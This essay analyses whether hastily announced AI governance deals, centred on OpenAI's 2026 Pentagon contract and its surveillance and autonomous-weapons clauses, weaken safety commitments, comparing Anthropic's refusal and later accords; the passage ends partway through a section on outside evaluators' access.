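# Do rushed AI governance deals weaken safety commitments inside AI labs, and which internal safeguards help?

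## What a governance announcement commits a lab to

In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics and consumer hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the company's new agreement to supply AI models to the Pentagon. In a post reproduced in TechRadar's *OpenAI's head of robotics resigns over Pentagon deal*, she complained that "the announcement was rushed without the guardrails defined" and called this "a governance concern first and foremost". Her complaint implies that such an announcement commits a company to something, and that the commitment can be more or less complete when announced.

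OpenAI is one of a handful of frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. A wave of US state laws already requires transparency plans and critical incident reports from these labs, according to the law firm briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Congress is also considering a federal bill. For much else, the public depends on governance announcements, in which a lab says it has accepted limits or oversight. These limits are called guardrails. A lab may also declare red lines, which are uses it says it will not allow under any terms.

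### Three kinds of announcement

A lab can announce a contract with a customer, a voluntary agreement with a government, or a pledge of its own. The three are often worded similarly, but they differ in who can enforce them and who can change them.

Only the parties can enforce a contract, and when the customer is the federal government, they do not have equal power. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that the usual rules, set by the Federal Acquisition Regulation, let an agency end a contract for its own convenience or order changes to it. A contractor who objects must typically keep performing and seek a remedy later, usually money. Press reports suggest that recent military AI deals are "other transactions", flexible agreements outside that regulation. Under such an agreement, a lab has only the dispute procedures and termination rights it negotiated. If the model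 reaches the military inside another company's product, as Anthropic's Claude did through a Palantir system, the lab's own agreement with the government may not settle how the military uses it.

The purchasing route also determines whose terms the parties start from. Tillipman explains in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026) that an agency buying a commercial product normally accepts the vendor's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy. An agency that orders through a government-wide master agreement gets the terms the central purchasing office negotiated. She notes that vendors routinely restrict government use of their products, so a lab that asks for a guardrail is making an ordinary request.

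The parties can amend a contract by agreement, but a change in the law can also alter what a contract allows if it permits "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says that its Pentagon contract holds the government to the surveillance and weapons rules in force at signing. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues instead, from Supreme Court precedent and contract doctrine, that "lawful purposes" means purposes lawful at the time of performance. Tillipman found limited support for OpenAI's reading in the published excerpt, which cites one Pentagon directive by its date, and concluded that the answer depends on wording OpenAI has not released. If OpenAI's reading is wrong, the Pentagon could loosen one of the guardrails by revising its own directive.

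A voluntary accord is harder to enforce. The White House obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies in 2023, and on 29 September 2026 six companies signed its one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Voluntary measures carry no penalties for non-compliance, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023) argues that they can be enforced indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can act against a company whose public promises mislead consumers, and the states have nearly identical powers. The FTC had already brought cases against firms that falsely claimed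 to follow voluntary data-transfer schemes. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency published a proposed policy statement that AI products are not exempt from the ban on deception, which covers material claims likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is harder to show that a company broke a promise when the promise is vague.

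Governments and signatories can both change what an accord covers. The July 2023 commitments applied to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Under the 2026 accord, the companies will meet to establish standards and best practices, so they will write much of the detail of a text that is supposed to restrain them.

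A lab can rewrite at will any pledge it makes alone. The main example is the safety framework, a lab's published policy on which risks it measures and what it must do before training or releasing a model. The FTC can act against misleading claims, including those in blog posts and company policies. Otherwise, enforcement depends on what staff, customers and the press will tolerate.

One document can mix these kinds. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, OpenAI pledges as a red line that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause further down bars such use only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A reader who mistakes the pledge for the contract will overestimate what the Pentagon agreed to.

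### Three forms of guardrail

Guardrails can take three forms. The weapons clause is a contractual guardrail. A lab might also use a technical control, such as a classifier, which is a program that screens requests to the model and blocks those of a forbidden type. The lab might also give a person authority to step in, such as a safety researcher who can suspend a customer's access while she investigates a suspicious use.

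A breach of contract leads to a dispute that the parties settle months or years later, whereas a classifier can stop a prohibited use as it happens. Tillipman therefore thinks that OpenAI's technical controls may be the most meaningful protection in its deal, at least on paper. OpenAI runs the models on its own cloud service and says that it keeps "full discretion" over the safety software around them. But that discretion would also let OpenAI relax a classifier on its own, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Some of the systems did not yet exist at the time of the announcement. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would enforce its red lines partly through technical systems it "plans to build".

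The forms can also conflict. If a classifier blocks a use that the contract permits as lawful, the published terms do not settle which side must give way. A Pentagon strategy memo of January 2026 suggests the department would want the use allowed, since it tells officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

A promise to involve people is the easiest kind of commitment to overstate in an announcement. OpenAI promised to keep security-cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop" but did not say whether any of them could stop a particular use. Giving advice is not the same as having a decision right, which is the formal power to approve, delay or block something. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff at a company meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

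### What a fully defined guardrail states

A guardrail is fully defined when its text states what conduct it covers, who is responsible for it, when it takes effect, how it will be checked, and what happens after a breach. Wang and colleagues arrived at much the same requirements when they tried to grade companies on the 2023 commitments. The text gave no criteria for whether a company had done enough, so they had to break eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score companies. They recommend that future commitments state their goal and what evidence would count as completion, address the specific companies they fit, and let the public verify the results, for example through a report after six months.

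Familiar phrases can mislead readers about which conduct an announcement rules out. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* asked what "mass domestic surveillance" covered in OpenAI's contract and which forms of it OpenAI believed the law allowed. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune that American agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers, and that an AI system that analyses enough of it could in effect carry out mass surveillance without breaking any law. A press release could therefore use the same words for a ban on unlawful surveillance alone and for a broader ban that also covers purchased data.

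Responsibility for a commitment includes deciding doubtful cases. According to Tillipman, Anthropic reportedly sought explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's contract defines similar limits by reference to existing law and policy, which leaves the Pentagon to interpret them. If the text names a team, it also needs to give that team some power. The 2023 commitments included "empowering trust and safety teams", and the 2026 accord, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has each company "empower an internal team". An outsider could not tell from either phrase whether such a team can delay a release.

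A company is late in keeping a promise only once a deadline has passed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories agreed on deadlines for several of its steps only on 3 December 2026, about two months after signing. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of that year. Until then, a company that had done neither could still accurately say it was keeping its word.

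OpenAI says its cloud deployment allows it to "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the red lines. OpenAI runs that check itself, so it is independent only of the Pentagon. The accord brings in an outside auditor, but, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes, it does not set a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass quite different tests.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated it. Termination would withdraw the technology altogether, and only after the forbidden use had taken place. A better-defined guardrail would include a lesser remedy, such as a right to suspend one use while the parties investigate.

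### Four claims in the word "undermine"

Critics who say that rushed deals weaken safety commitments may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

They may mean that the terms came out weaker than they would have been. Since that alternative deal never existed, the best evidence would be drafts that show protections being removed as a deadline approached. Without such drafts, the deal can be compared with a rival's terms from the same customer or with the lab's own earlier contract. The blogger thezvi attempts such a comparison in *A Tale of Three Contracts* and finds that Anthropic too was willing to weaken some restrictions from its previous contract, though it kept a version of two red lines. OpenAI maintains that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment. A quick improvement after the announcement, such as the surveillance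 wording that OpenAI added within days, suggests that better terms had been available. It is not conclusive, because Tillipman attributes that amendment to a public backlash, which may have given OpenAI leverage that it lacked in private talks.

Weakening can also mean that the lab later narrows its promise. The evidence for this would be dated versions of the text that show new exceptions, softer verbs or postponed deadlines. Text that stays the same or becomes stricter counts against the claim, though not decisively, because whoever interprets a clause can narrow it without changing the wording. A revision alone doesn't show weakening, since it can also broaden a promise. The White House's change of scope in 2023 extended the commitments to models that trailed the industry's best, which made them broader for companies behind the frontier.

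The harm may instead be that staff stop trusting or using internal procedures. Relevant evidence includes resignations that cite process, surveys, and records of how many concerns employees raise and what happens to them. A drop in reported concerns may mean fewer problems or less faith in reporting. Timing also matters when judging whether an announcement caused the harm. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo*, 96 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter to their leadership about military use before the company announced its deal. The announcement therefore cannot have caused them to turn to public pressure, though it may have affected their confidence afterwards.

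Finally, other labs may lower their own terms in response. If a rival dropped a restriction soon afterwards and cited the first deal, that would be strong evidence of this effect. A rival keeping its restriction and still winning the business would be evidence against it. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, which could spread the deal's protections or its gaps. But labs could also converge on weaker terms because they face the same buyer, regardless of what competitors signed. The January memo required "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI service contracts within 180 days, and the government has since drafted a similar clause for civilian purchases.

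### Haste and its causes

Altman called OpenAI's deal "definitely rushed", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026), but the hurry may not have weakened the terms. Companies often rush because something has gone wrong, such as a customer's ultimatum or a rival's sudden exclusion, and the same trouble can weaken their bargaining position however long they take. Here, one policy created pressure both to hurry and to accept weaker terms. The January memo required "any lawful use" terms and set a "speed first" approach, on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". OpenAI might have faced the same demand and signed the same clause even with six more months. Anthropic negotiated for several weeks, kept its red lines and lost the business.

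Rushing a deal can still weaken its terms. Agencies tend to avoid slower, fully negotiated procurement for AI, although it gives them the most room to write tailored terms, and people with two days to draft a clause will leave hard words undefined. A record of how each gap arose would distinguish these effects from those of weak bargaining power. If safety staff proposed a definition of surveillance and the company announced the deal before anyone had considered it, haste is to blame. If the lab proposed the definition and the Pentagon refused it, more time would probably have changed little. Or perhaps nobody wanted the definition. According to Kelley Drye's analysis of the 2023 commitments, the companies agreed only to what they wanted, which can produce vague terms even without a deadline.

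Without such records, the next best evidence would be a comparison of hurried and unhurried deals with the same customer under the same policy, but few such pairs exist. The Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025, before the January 2026 memo, so any difference between those terms and the 2026 terms would reflect the new policy as well as the rush.

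## The OpenAI agreement with the Pentagon

The talks that Anthropic and OpenAI each held with the Pentagon in early 2026 come closest to such a pair. Both labs wanted to keep their models out of mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and both were asked to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic negotiated for weeks without reaching a deal. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and agreed on changes to it three days later.

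### From the first contracts to a resignation

OpenAI and Anthropic had held Pentagon contracts since July 2025, when the department's digital and AI office announced awards to them and to Google and xAI (CDAO, 2025). According to The Next Web, Anthropic was the only AI company with clearance to operate on the Pentagon's classified networks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon sought new terms for classified use. Anthropic would not sign without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

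On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. Just after that order, Altman told a meeting of all OpenAI staff that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, based this account of the meeting on a summary and a source who was there. A few hours after the meeting, Altman announced on X that the two sides had reached an agreement. Less than a day after his post, Trump announced airstrikes on Iran (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*), so the Pentagon was replacing its main classified AI supplier just before a war.

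OpenAI published its account of the deal, with excerpts from the contract, on Saturday 28 February. By Monday 2 March, it had agreed with the Pentagon to add extra wording on surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* reports that Altman had approached Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract.

On the same Monday, Altman wrote to employees that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said the issues were complex and demanded "clear communication", and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He regretted the timing of the announcement and how it looked, but he did not say that the rush had weakened the terms, which is what his critics believe.

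Kalinowski announced her resignation on Saturday 7 March, eight days after the deal.

### How long the talks lasted and who took part

The Next Web reports that Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon lasted several weeks. It is less clear when OpenAI's began, but Axios reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon started working on an alternative as the Anthropic negotiations were deteriorating, which suggests they had days or perhaps a few weeks. OpenAI says it had earlier held back from classified work because its safeguards were not ready, and that it had been working to prepare them. It may therefore have had much more time to develop the safeguards than to negotiate the contract wording.

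Contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit complicate this chronology. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a form, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of its 2025 contract. The two sides were therefore already revising the contract three weeks before the announcement, although the form does not show that they were discussing red lines.

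The expanded version that the Pentagon released also calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines military requests. OpenAI says this version was an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI rejected the wording and that the department removed it. Biddle points out that the lawsuit sought only final documents and that none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. It is still not publicly settled whether this version was a draft or the signed contract.

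If OpenAI is right, it privately got an unwelcome term removed before any public outcry. If the released text is the signed one, it is hard to reconcile with what Altman told staff on 27 February, that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do something it had refused to do.

Very little is known about which OpenAI employees had a say in the agreement. Goldman names two officials who spoke at the staff meeting: Sasha Baker, head of national security policy, and Katrina Mulligan, who leads national security work in OpenAI's government business. The rest of the staff learned of a possible deal a few hours before the public did, which doesn't amount to consultation. Neither Goldman's report nor OpenAI's post mentions whether safety researchers or any board committee read the clauses that gave the researchers a role. The accounts of Anthropic's talks don't identify which of its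 staff helped set its position, either. Anthropic spent longer negotiating, but that doesn't establish that it consulted more widely.

Staff at the OpenAI meeting heard that foreign surveillance had troubled their leaders most. The leaders worried that AI-driven surveillance could threaten democracy, but they accepted the argument that national security officers "can't do their jobs" without spying abroad. The limits OpenAI published protect only Americans. Anthropic took a similar position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work, according to the newsletter writer Jack Poulson.

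### What OpenAI had defined by 28 February

OpenAI's first post set out three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also described three practical protections. The models would run only in the cloud. OpenAI would control the "safety stack", the technical, policy and human controls between the model and the user. OpenAI staff with security clearances would work alongside the military.

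The cloud restriction was the clearest of these. OpenAI would not install its models on "edge" devices, which could include drones and aircraft, and it argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model installed on one. The restriction covers a weapon that carries the model on board, but it has less bearing on a model that helps pick targets from a distant server. The Intercept, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model for "target identification" in Iran. OpenAI's red line would not clearly rule out the same use of its own model if an officer approved each strike.

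The promise about staff was vaguer, and the released papers only partly clarify it. A contract amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to help government employees set up and use the system, and allows the company to send its engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. These terms describe technical help and do not give the engineers power over how the military uses the model.

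Any such power may be in another section of the same amendment, "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The Intercept found no similar section in the papers released for Google and xAI, which gives some support to OpenAI's claim that its agreement has unusual protections. However, the government had not yet handed over the other labs' contracts for classified networks, so the comparison is between OpenAI's classified deal and its rivals' earlier ones.

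### What changed by 2 March

OpenAI has published excerpts of the contract from both dates. Side by side, they show that the changes concern surveillance and nothing else.

| Subject | Published on 28 February | Published on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Use for "all lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and oversight protocols | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with" the listed authorities | Adds a ban on intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
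| Commercially bought data | No mention | The Pentagon "understands" the new limit to cover deliberate tracking with such data |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | Any intelligence work with private information must follow the listed laws, orders and directives | OpenAI reports an assurance that these agencies will not use its services, but quotes no clause |
| Domestic law enforcement | None, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit | No change |
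| Autonomous weapons | The system may not independently direct them where law, regulation or policy requires human control | No change |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The system may not take over decisions that the same rules reserve for a human | No change |

The main improvement in the new wording is that it mentions purchased data. The first version named only "private information", which Axios explains would have left location records, web browsing histories and financial details bought from data brokers "up for grabs". The new wording also goes further than the earlier phrase "unconstrained monitoring", which seemed to allow monitoring of Americans as long as it had some constraint. OpenAI describes the March language as an addition, so the earlier phrase may still be in the agreement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the amendment a "significant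 improvement" on surveillance (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). He added that it did not address autonomous weapons and was not presented as doing so.

The exclusion of intelligence agencies is less secure than the rest because the public has seen only descriptions of it. Mulligan said that the agreement barred the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. OpenAI's post says that serving such agencies would require "a new agreement", whereas Altman said it would take "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract. Amending a contract is usually easier than negotiating a new one. The exclusion also may not cover bodies that work closely with the intelligence agencies. Poulson reports that OpenAI won a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, a military command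 that has long shared its leader with the NSA.

No signed copy of the March wording is public, and it is unclear whether it took effect. Axios reported at the time that the parties had not formally signed it. OpenAI's spokesman said in September that the signed agreement reflects the three red lines, but those date from February, before the new wording. The Intercept's account of the released papers describes the amendment of 27 February but none containing the March wording. The Pentagon may well have signed it since.

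OpenAI's own summaries of its red lines add to the uncertainty because they differ. After Kalinowski resigned, a spokesperson described the red lines as "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). In the national security principles that OpenAI published on 8 July, the first red line is again "mass domestic surveillance", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contract clause added in March omits "mass", so it covers more than the July pledge.

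### Three disputed phrases

The phrase "all lawful purposes" lets the Pentagon do anything the law allows unless another clause prohibits it, so gaps in the law carry over into the contract. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and she asked how the department decides what level is appropriate. OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where some rule requires human control, so its scope depends partly on the Pentagon's answer.

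On surveillance, OpenAI replies that the Pentagon already regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and that the contract makes this explicit. Amodei argues that the law "has not yet caught up" with what AI can do, according to Fortune (2026). Both could be right if the Pentagon doesn't count analyzing lawfully bought records as mass surveillance. *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* (Field, 2026) takes the harsher view that Altman misstates the law.

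The word "intentionally" narrows the March clause. Suppose an analyst asks the model to search a purchased set of phone locations for a suspected foreign agent, and the model analyzes the movements of thousands of Americans to find him. The Pentagon could say it never intended to watch those people. Intelligence agencies call this kind of by-product "incidental collection", and Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts permit incidental surveillance. The clause's second sentence, which OpenAI added "for the avoidance of doubt", bans "deliberate" tracking, so it doesn't settle whether incidental surveillance is allowed.

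The clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which can be read in two ways. It might mean that the Pentagon will refrain from surveillance only to the extent that the law requires, in which case the clause adds little to the law. Or it might introduce a separate promise that is compatible with existing law. The sentence about bought data supports the second reading. Agencies may lawfully buy such data, so a ban that only repeated the law would not cover it, and lawyers generally avoid interpretations that make part of a contract pointless. Still, the sentence records what the department "understands" the limit to mean, which is weaker than a plain prohibition. With more time, a careful drafter might have removed the ambiguity by deleting the opening phrase, if the Pentagon had agreed.

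### OpenAI's case for the deal

OpenAI argues that people are judging its agreement by the wrong standard. It says other labs reduced or removed their technical guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, which are written rules that a customer can break. Its own approach combines contract terms with a cloud deployment, classifiers, cleared staff and existing law, so that if one layer is weak, the others may still provide protection. It refuses to supply models without safety training. It also cites its red line on high-stakes automated decisions, which it says Anthropic did not have. For these reasons, OpenAI claims that, "based on what we know", its agreement provides better guarantees than Anthropic's original contract.

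OpenAI's second argument is that it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI industry. OpenAI says it asked the government to offer every lab the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic, and said that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. After the announcement, Altman kept pressing for Anthropic to get the same terms. If he believed that a quick deal would prevent what he called "a much worse outcome", he had a reason to move fast beyond winning a customer, although the deal did not prevent the designation.

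OpenAI also thinks that elected governments should settle these questions. It says that the US military needs strong models because potential adversaries are adopting AI, and that a company's role is to help inform decisions about its use, "not make them alone". The July principles support legislation on the highest-risk military uses. This is a reasonable view of democratic authority, but it makes the contract's reliance on existing law more important, because Congress has not yet passed the rules that OpenAI would like to rely on.

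A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language shows the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

### The critics' case

Kalinowski wrote that AI has "an important role in national security", but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She said her objection was about "principle, not people" and expressed respect for Altman.

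Her resignation made news because she was senior, but her seniority does not show that she witnessed the negotiations. *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that she had led hardware and robotics teams since November 2024. She was not in charge of safety or the Pentagon contract, and she does not say in her public posts what drafts or discussions she saw. Her statement is good evidence that a senior colleague outside the deal found its guardrails undefined, but weaker evidence about how OpenAI drew them up. Altman's own description of the deal as rushed is better evidence on that point.

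Other critics objected to the secrecy. A week after the announcement, The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of the agreement and was essentially asking the public to trust it. OpenAI had not responded to a request for specific contract language. Nolan reports that some OpenAI staff and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and share their analysis with concerned employees. If lawyers had done this before the announcement, they might have noticed that the contract omitted bought data.

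A third complaint is that OpenAI weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that the labs "could have closed ranks" against the Pentagon, but instead let the administration play them off against one another. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines before taking the contract. No one can know whether a united refusal would have worked, but the Pentagon would have had at least one willing supplier without OpenAI, because xAI had reached a deal for classified use by 23 February, according to a report that Warren cites.

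### Anthropic's refusal and what it cost

Anthropic asked for limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and strike targets without direct human oversight. It reportedly also sought guarantees about commercially bought data. Nolan, citing *The Atlantic*, says Anthropic's insistence on firmer surveillance safeguards was a major reason the talks failed. So the Pentagon apparently gave OpenAI over a weekend something close to what it had refused Anthropic in weeks of private talks.

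The two sides still disagree about what Anthropic wanted. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC in November that the company's terms also forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those terms would be far broader than the two limits Anthropic describes. Personal friction also played some part. An OpenAI official told staff on 27 February that Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly through his blog posts, and the Pentagon official who spoke to Axios accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas".

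Anthropic lost the contract, and on 3 March Hegseth also formally designated it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work. He relied on two separate laws, and courts have disagreed about them.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under one law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which refers to "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion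 Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority found no link to Anthropic's public advocacy and concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a specific contract term.

The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the act required malicious intent, which nobody had shown. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026). The government opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge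 DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson has told MeriTalk that the department no longer uses Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

After the ruling, any lab that insists on guardrails in a defence contract risks more than that one contract. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could use the act against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The majority's reasoning might also extend to technical controls like OpenAI's, since a lab that runs its own classifiers can block a military request during an operation. OpenAI says the Pentagon has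 accepted those controls. But according to Warren, the Pentagon had also agreed to contractual limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and later sought to remove them.

Even a lab with strong terms may not know how the military uses its model. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and The Intercept reports that he said he did not know.

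### Later agreements and the papers still missing

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies. Warren lists them in her letter as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the start-up Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The Pentagon disclosed almost nothing about the terms beyond a standard of "lawful operational use". Warren asked for the full text of each contract by 20 July. She also asked whether all eight contracts had the same language, whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had denied to Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since 28 February.

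The answers to those questions help show whether OpenAI's deal raised or lowered the standard for other labs. If the Pentagon honoured OpenAI's request, the seven other companies could have accepted a ban on tracking Americans with bought data. If it did not, OpenAI's protections would be an exception that the Pentagon made under pressure. The published standard is compatible with both possibilities. It also matches the January policy, so rivals need not have copied OpenAI. Warren cites a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic, which had refused, to drop its objections. This suggests that the Pentagon saw each deal as leverage over Anthropic.

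The released papers from 2025 contain more about cooperation than about limits. All four labs agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join its tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, said that the extent of the collaboration "casts some doubt" on the limits the labs claim to have placed on military use. Her doubt is understandable, but labs can cooperate closely and still keep firm limits, and the clauses on those limits are not public.

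OpenAI's full contract is not public. The public has seen excerpts that OpenAI chose and papers that the government heavily redacted. The two parties partly dispute the status of those papers. In March, OpenAI said the Pentagon planned a working group of AI labs, cloud providers and defence officials to discuss new capabilities and privacy. Neither Warren's July letter nor The Intercept's September account of the contracts mentions the group, and it is unclear whether it has ever met.

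### Haste or bargaining power

The surveillance clause is the best evidence that haste weakened the first version. Anthropic had reportedly raised the question of bought data with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon, at least, knew about the gap when it negotiated with OpenAI. It then accepted a fix within three days. If the Pentagon cared as little about the point as its official claimed, OpenAI could probably have got the wording into the first version by asking for it on 27 February and waiting until Monday.

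But the Pentagon may have conceded only because of the public backlash, to which Tillipman attributes the amendment. Axios reports that an agreement with OpenAI appeared to be "on thin ice" unless the parties addressed the surveillance concerns, and the department had just expelled what had been the only lab cleared for its classified networks. OpenAI also had new reasons to push for changes. Its employees were protesting, some in an open letter, and The Next Web cites reports that removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent. Neither side had been under that pressure the previous Friday. If the backlash forced the concession, more weeks of private talks might have gained OpenAI nothing, as they had gained Anthropic nothing.

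The drafts exchanged before 27 February would show whether OpenAI asked for the wording on bought data and was refused, or never asked. Without them, it seems likely that both explanations hold to some degree. Outsiders could press for the missing wording only because OpenAI had published the clause. Disclosure helped, and a lab can disclose its terms before it signs, at least where secrecy rules and the customer allow it. Signing first and fixing the terms later worked for OpenAI over one weekend, with a customer that urgently needed a supplier, but another lab could not count on the same conditions.

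The published wording of the weapons clause, by contrast, did not change, even though critics attacked it just as publicly and Kalinowski resigned partly over the issue. Anthropic had pressed the same point for weeks and lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain. More deliberation inside OpenAI might have led it to decline the contract or describe the clause more candidly, but probably would not have won a stronger limit on weapons.

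## Outside evaluators and the White House accord: promises defined after the announcement

OpenAI needed the Pentagon's consent to put a limit into their contract, but it can let outside evaluators examine its models without any customer's consent. In September 2026 OpenAI promised them the kind of access its own employees have, and in November it agreed to considerably less. OpenAI controlled the access throughout, so bargaining with a stronger party cannot explain the difference.

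### The pledges of 12 September

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging labs to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He committed Anthropic to taking one step immediately, whatever its rivals did. It would give third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. The evaluators would check that Anthropic followed its own safety measures, report on incidents, and assess during training whether its models were aligned, meaning that they behaved as their developers intended. Amodei wanted every frontier lab to do the same. He argued that evaluators inside a company could check its practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

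Altman replied the same day. He called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a "great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same" and that OpenAI would "have more to share soon". He did not use the word "permanent" or list what the evaluators would do, so "the same" could mean Anthropic's whole commitment or only the access he had just mentioned.

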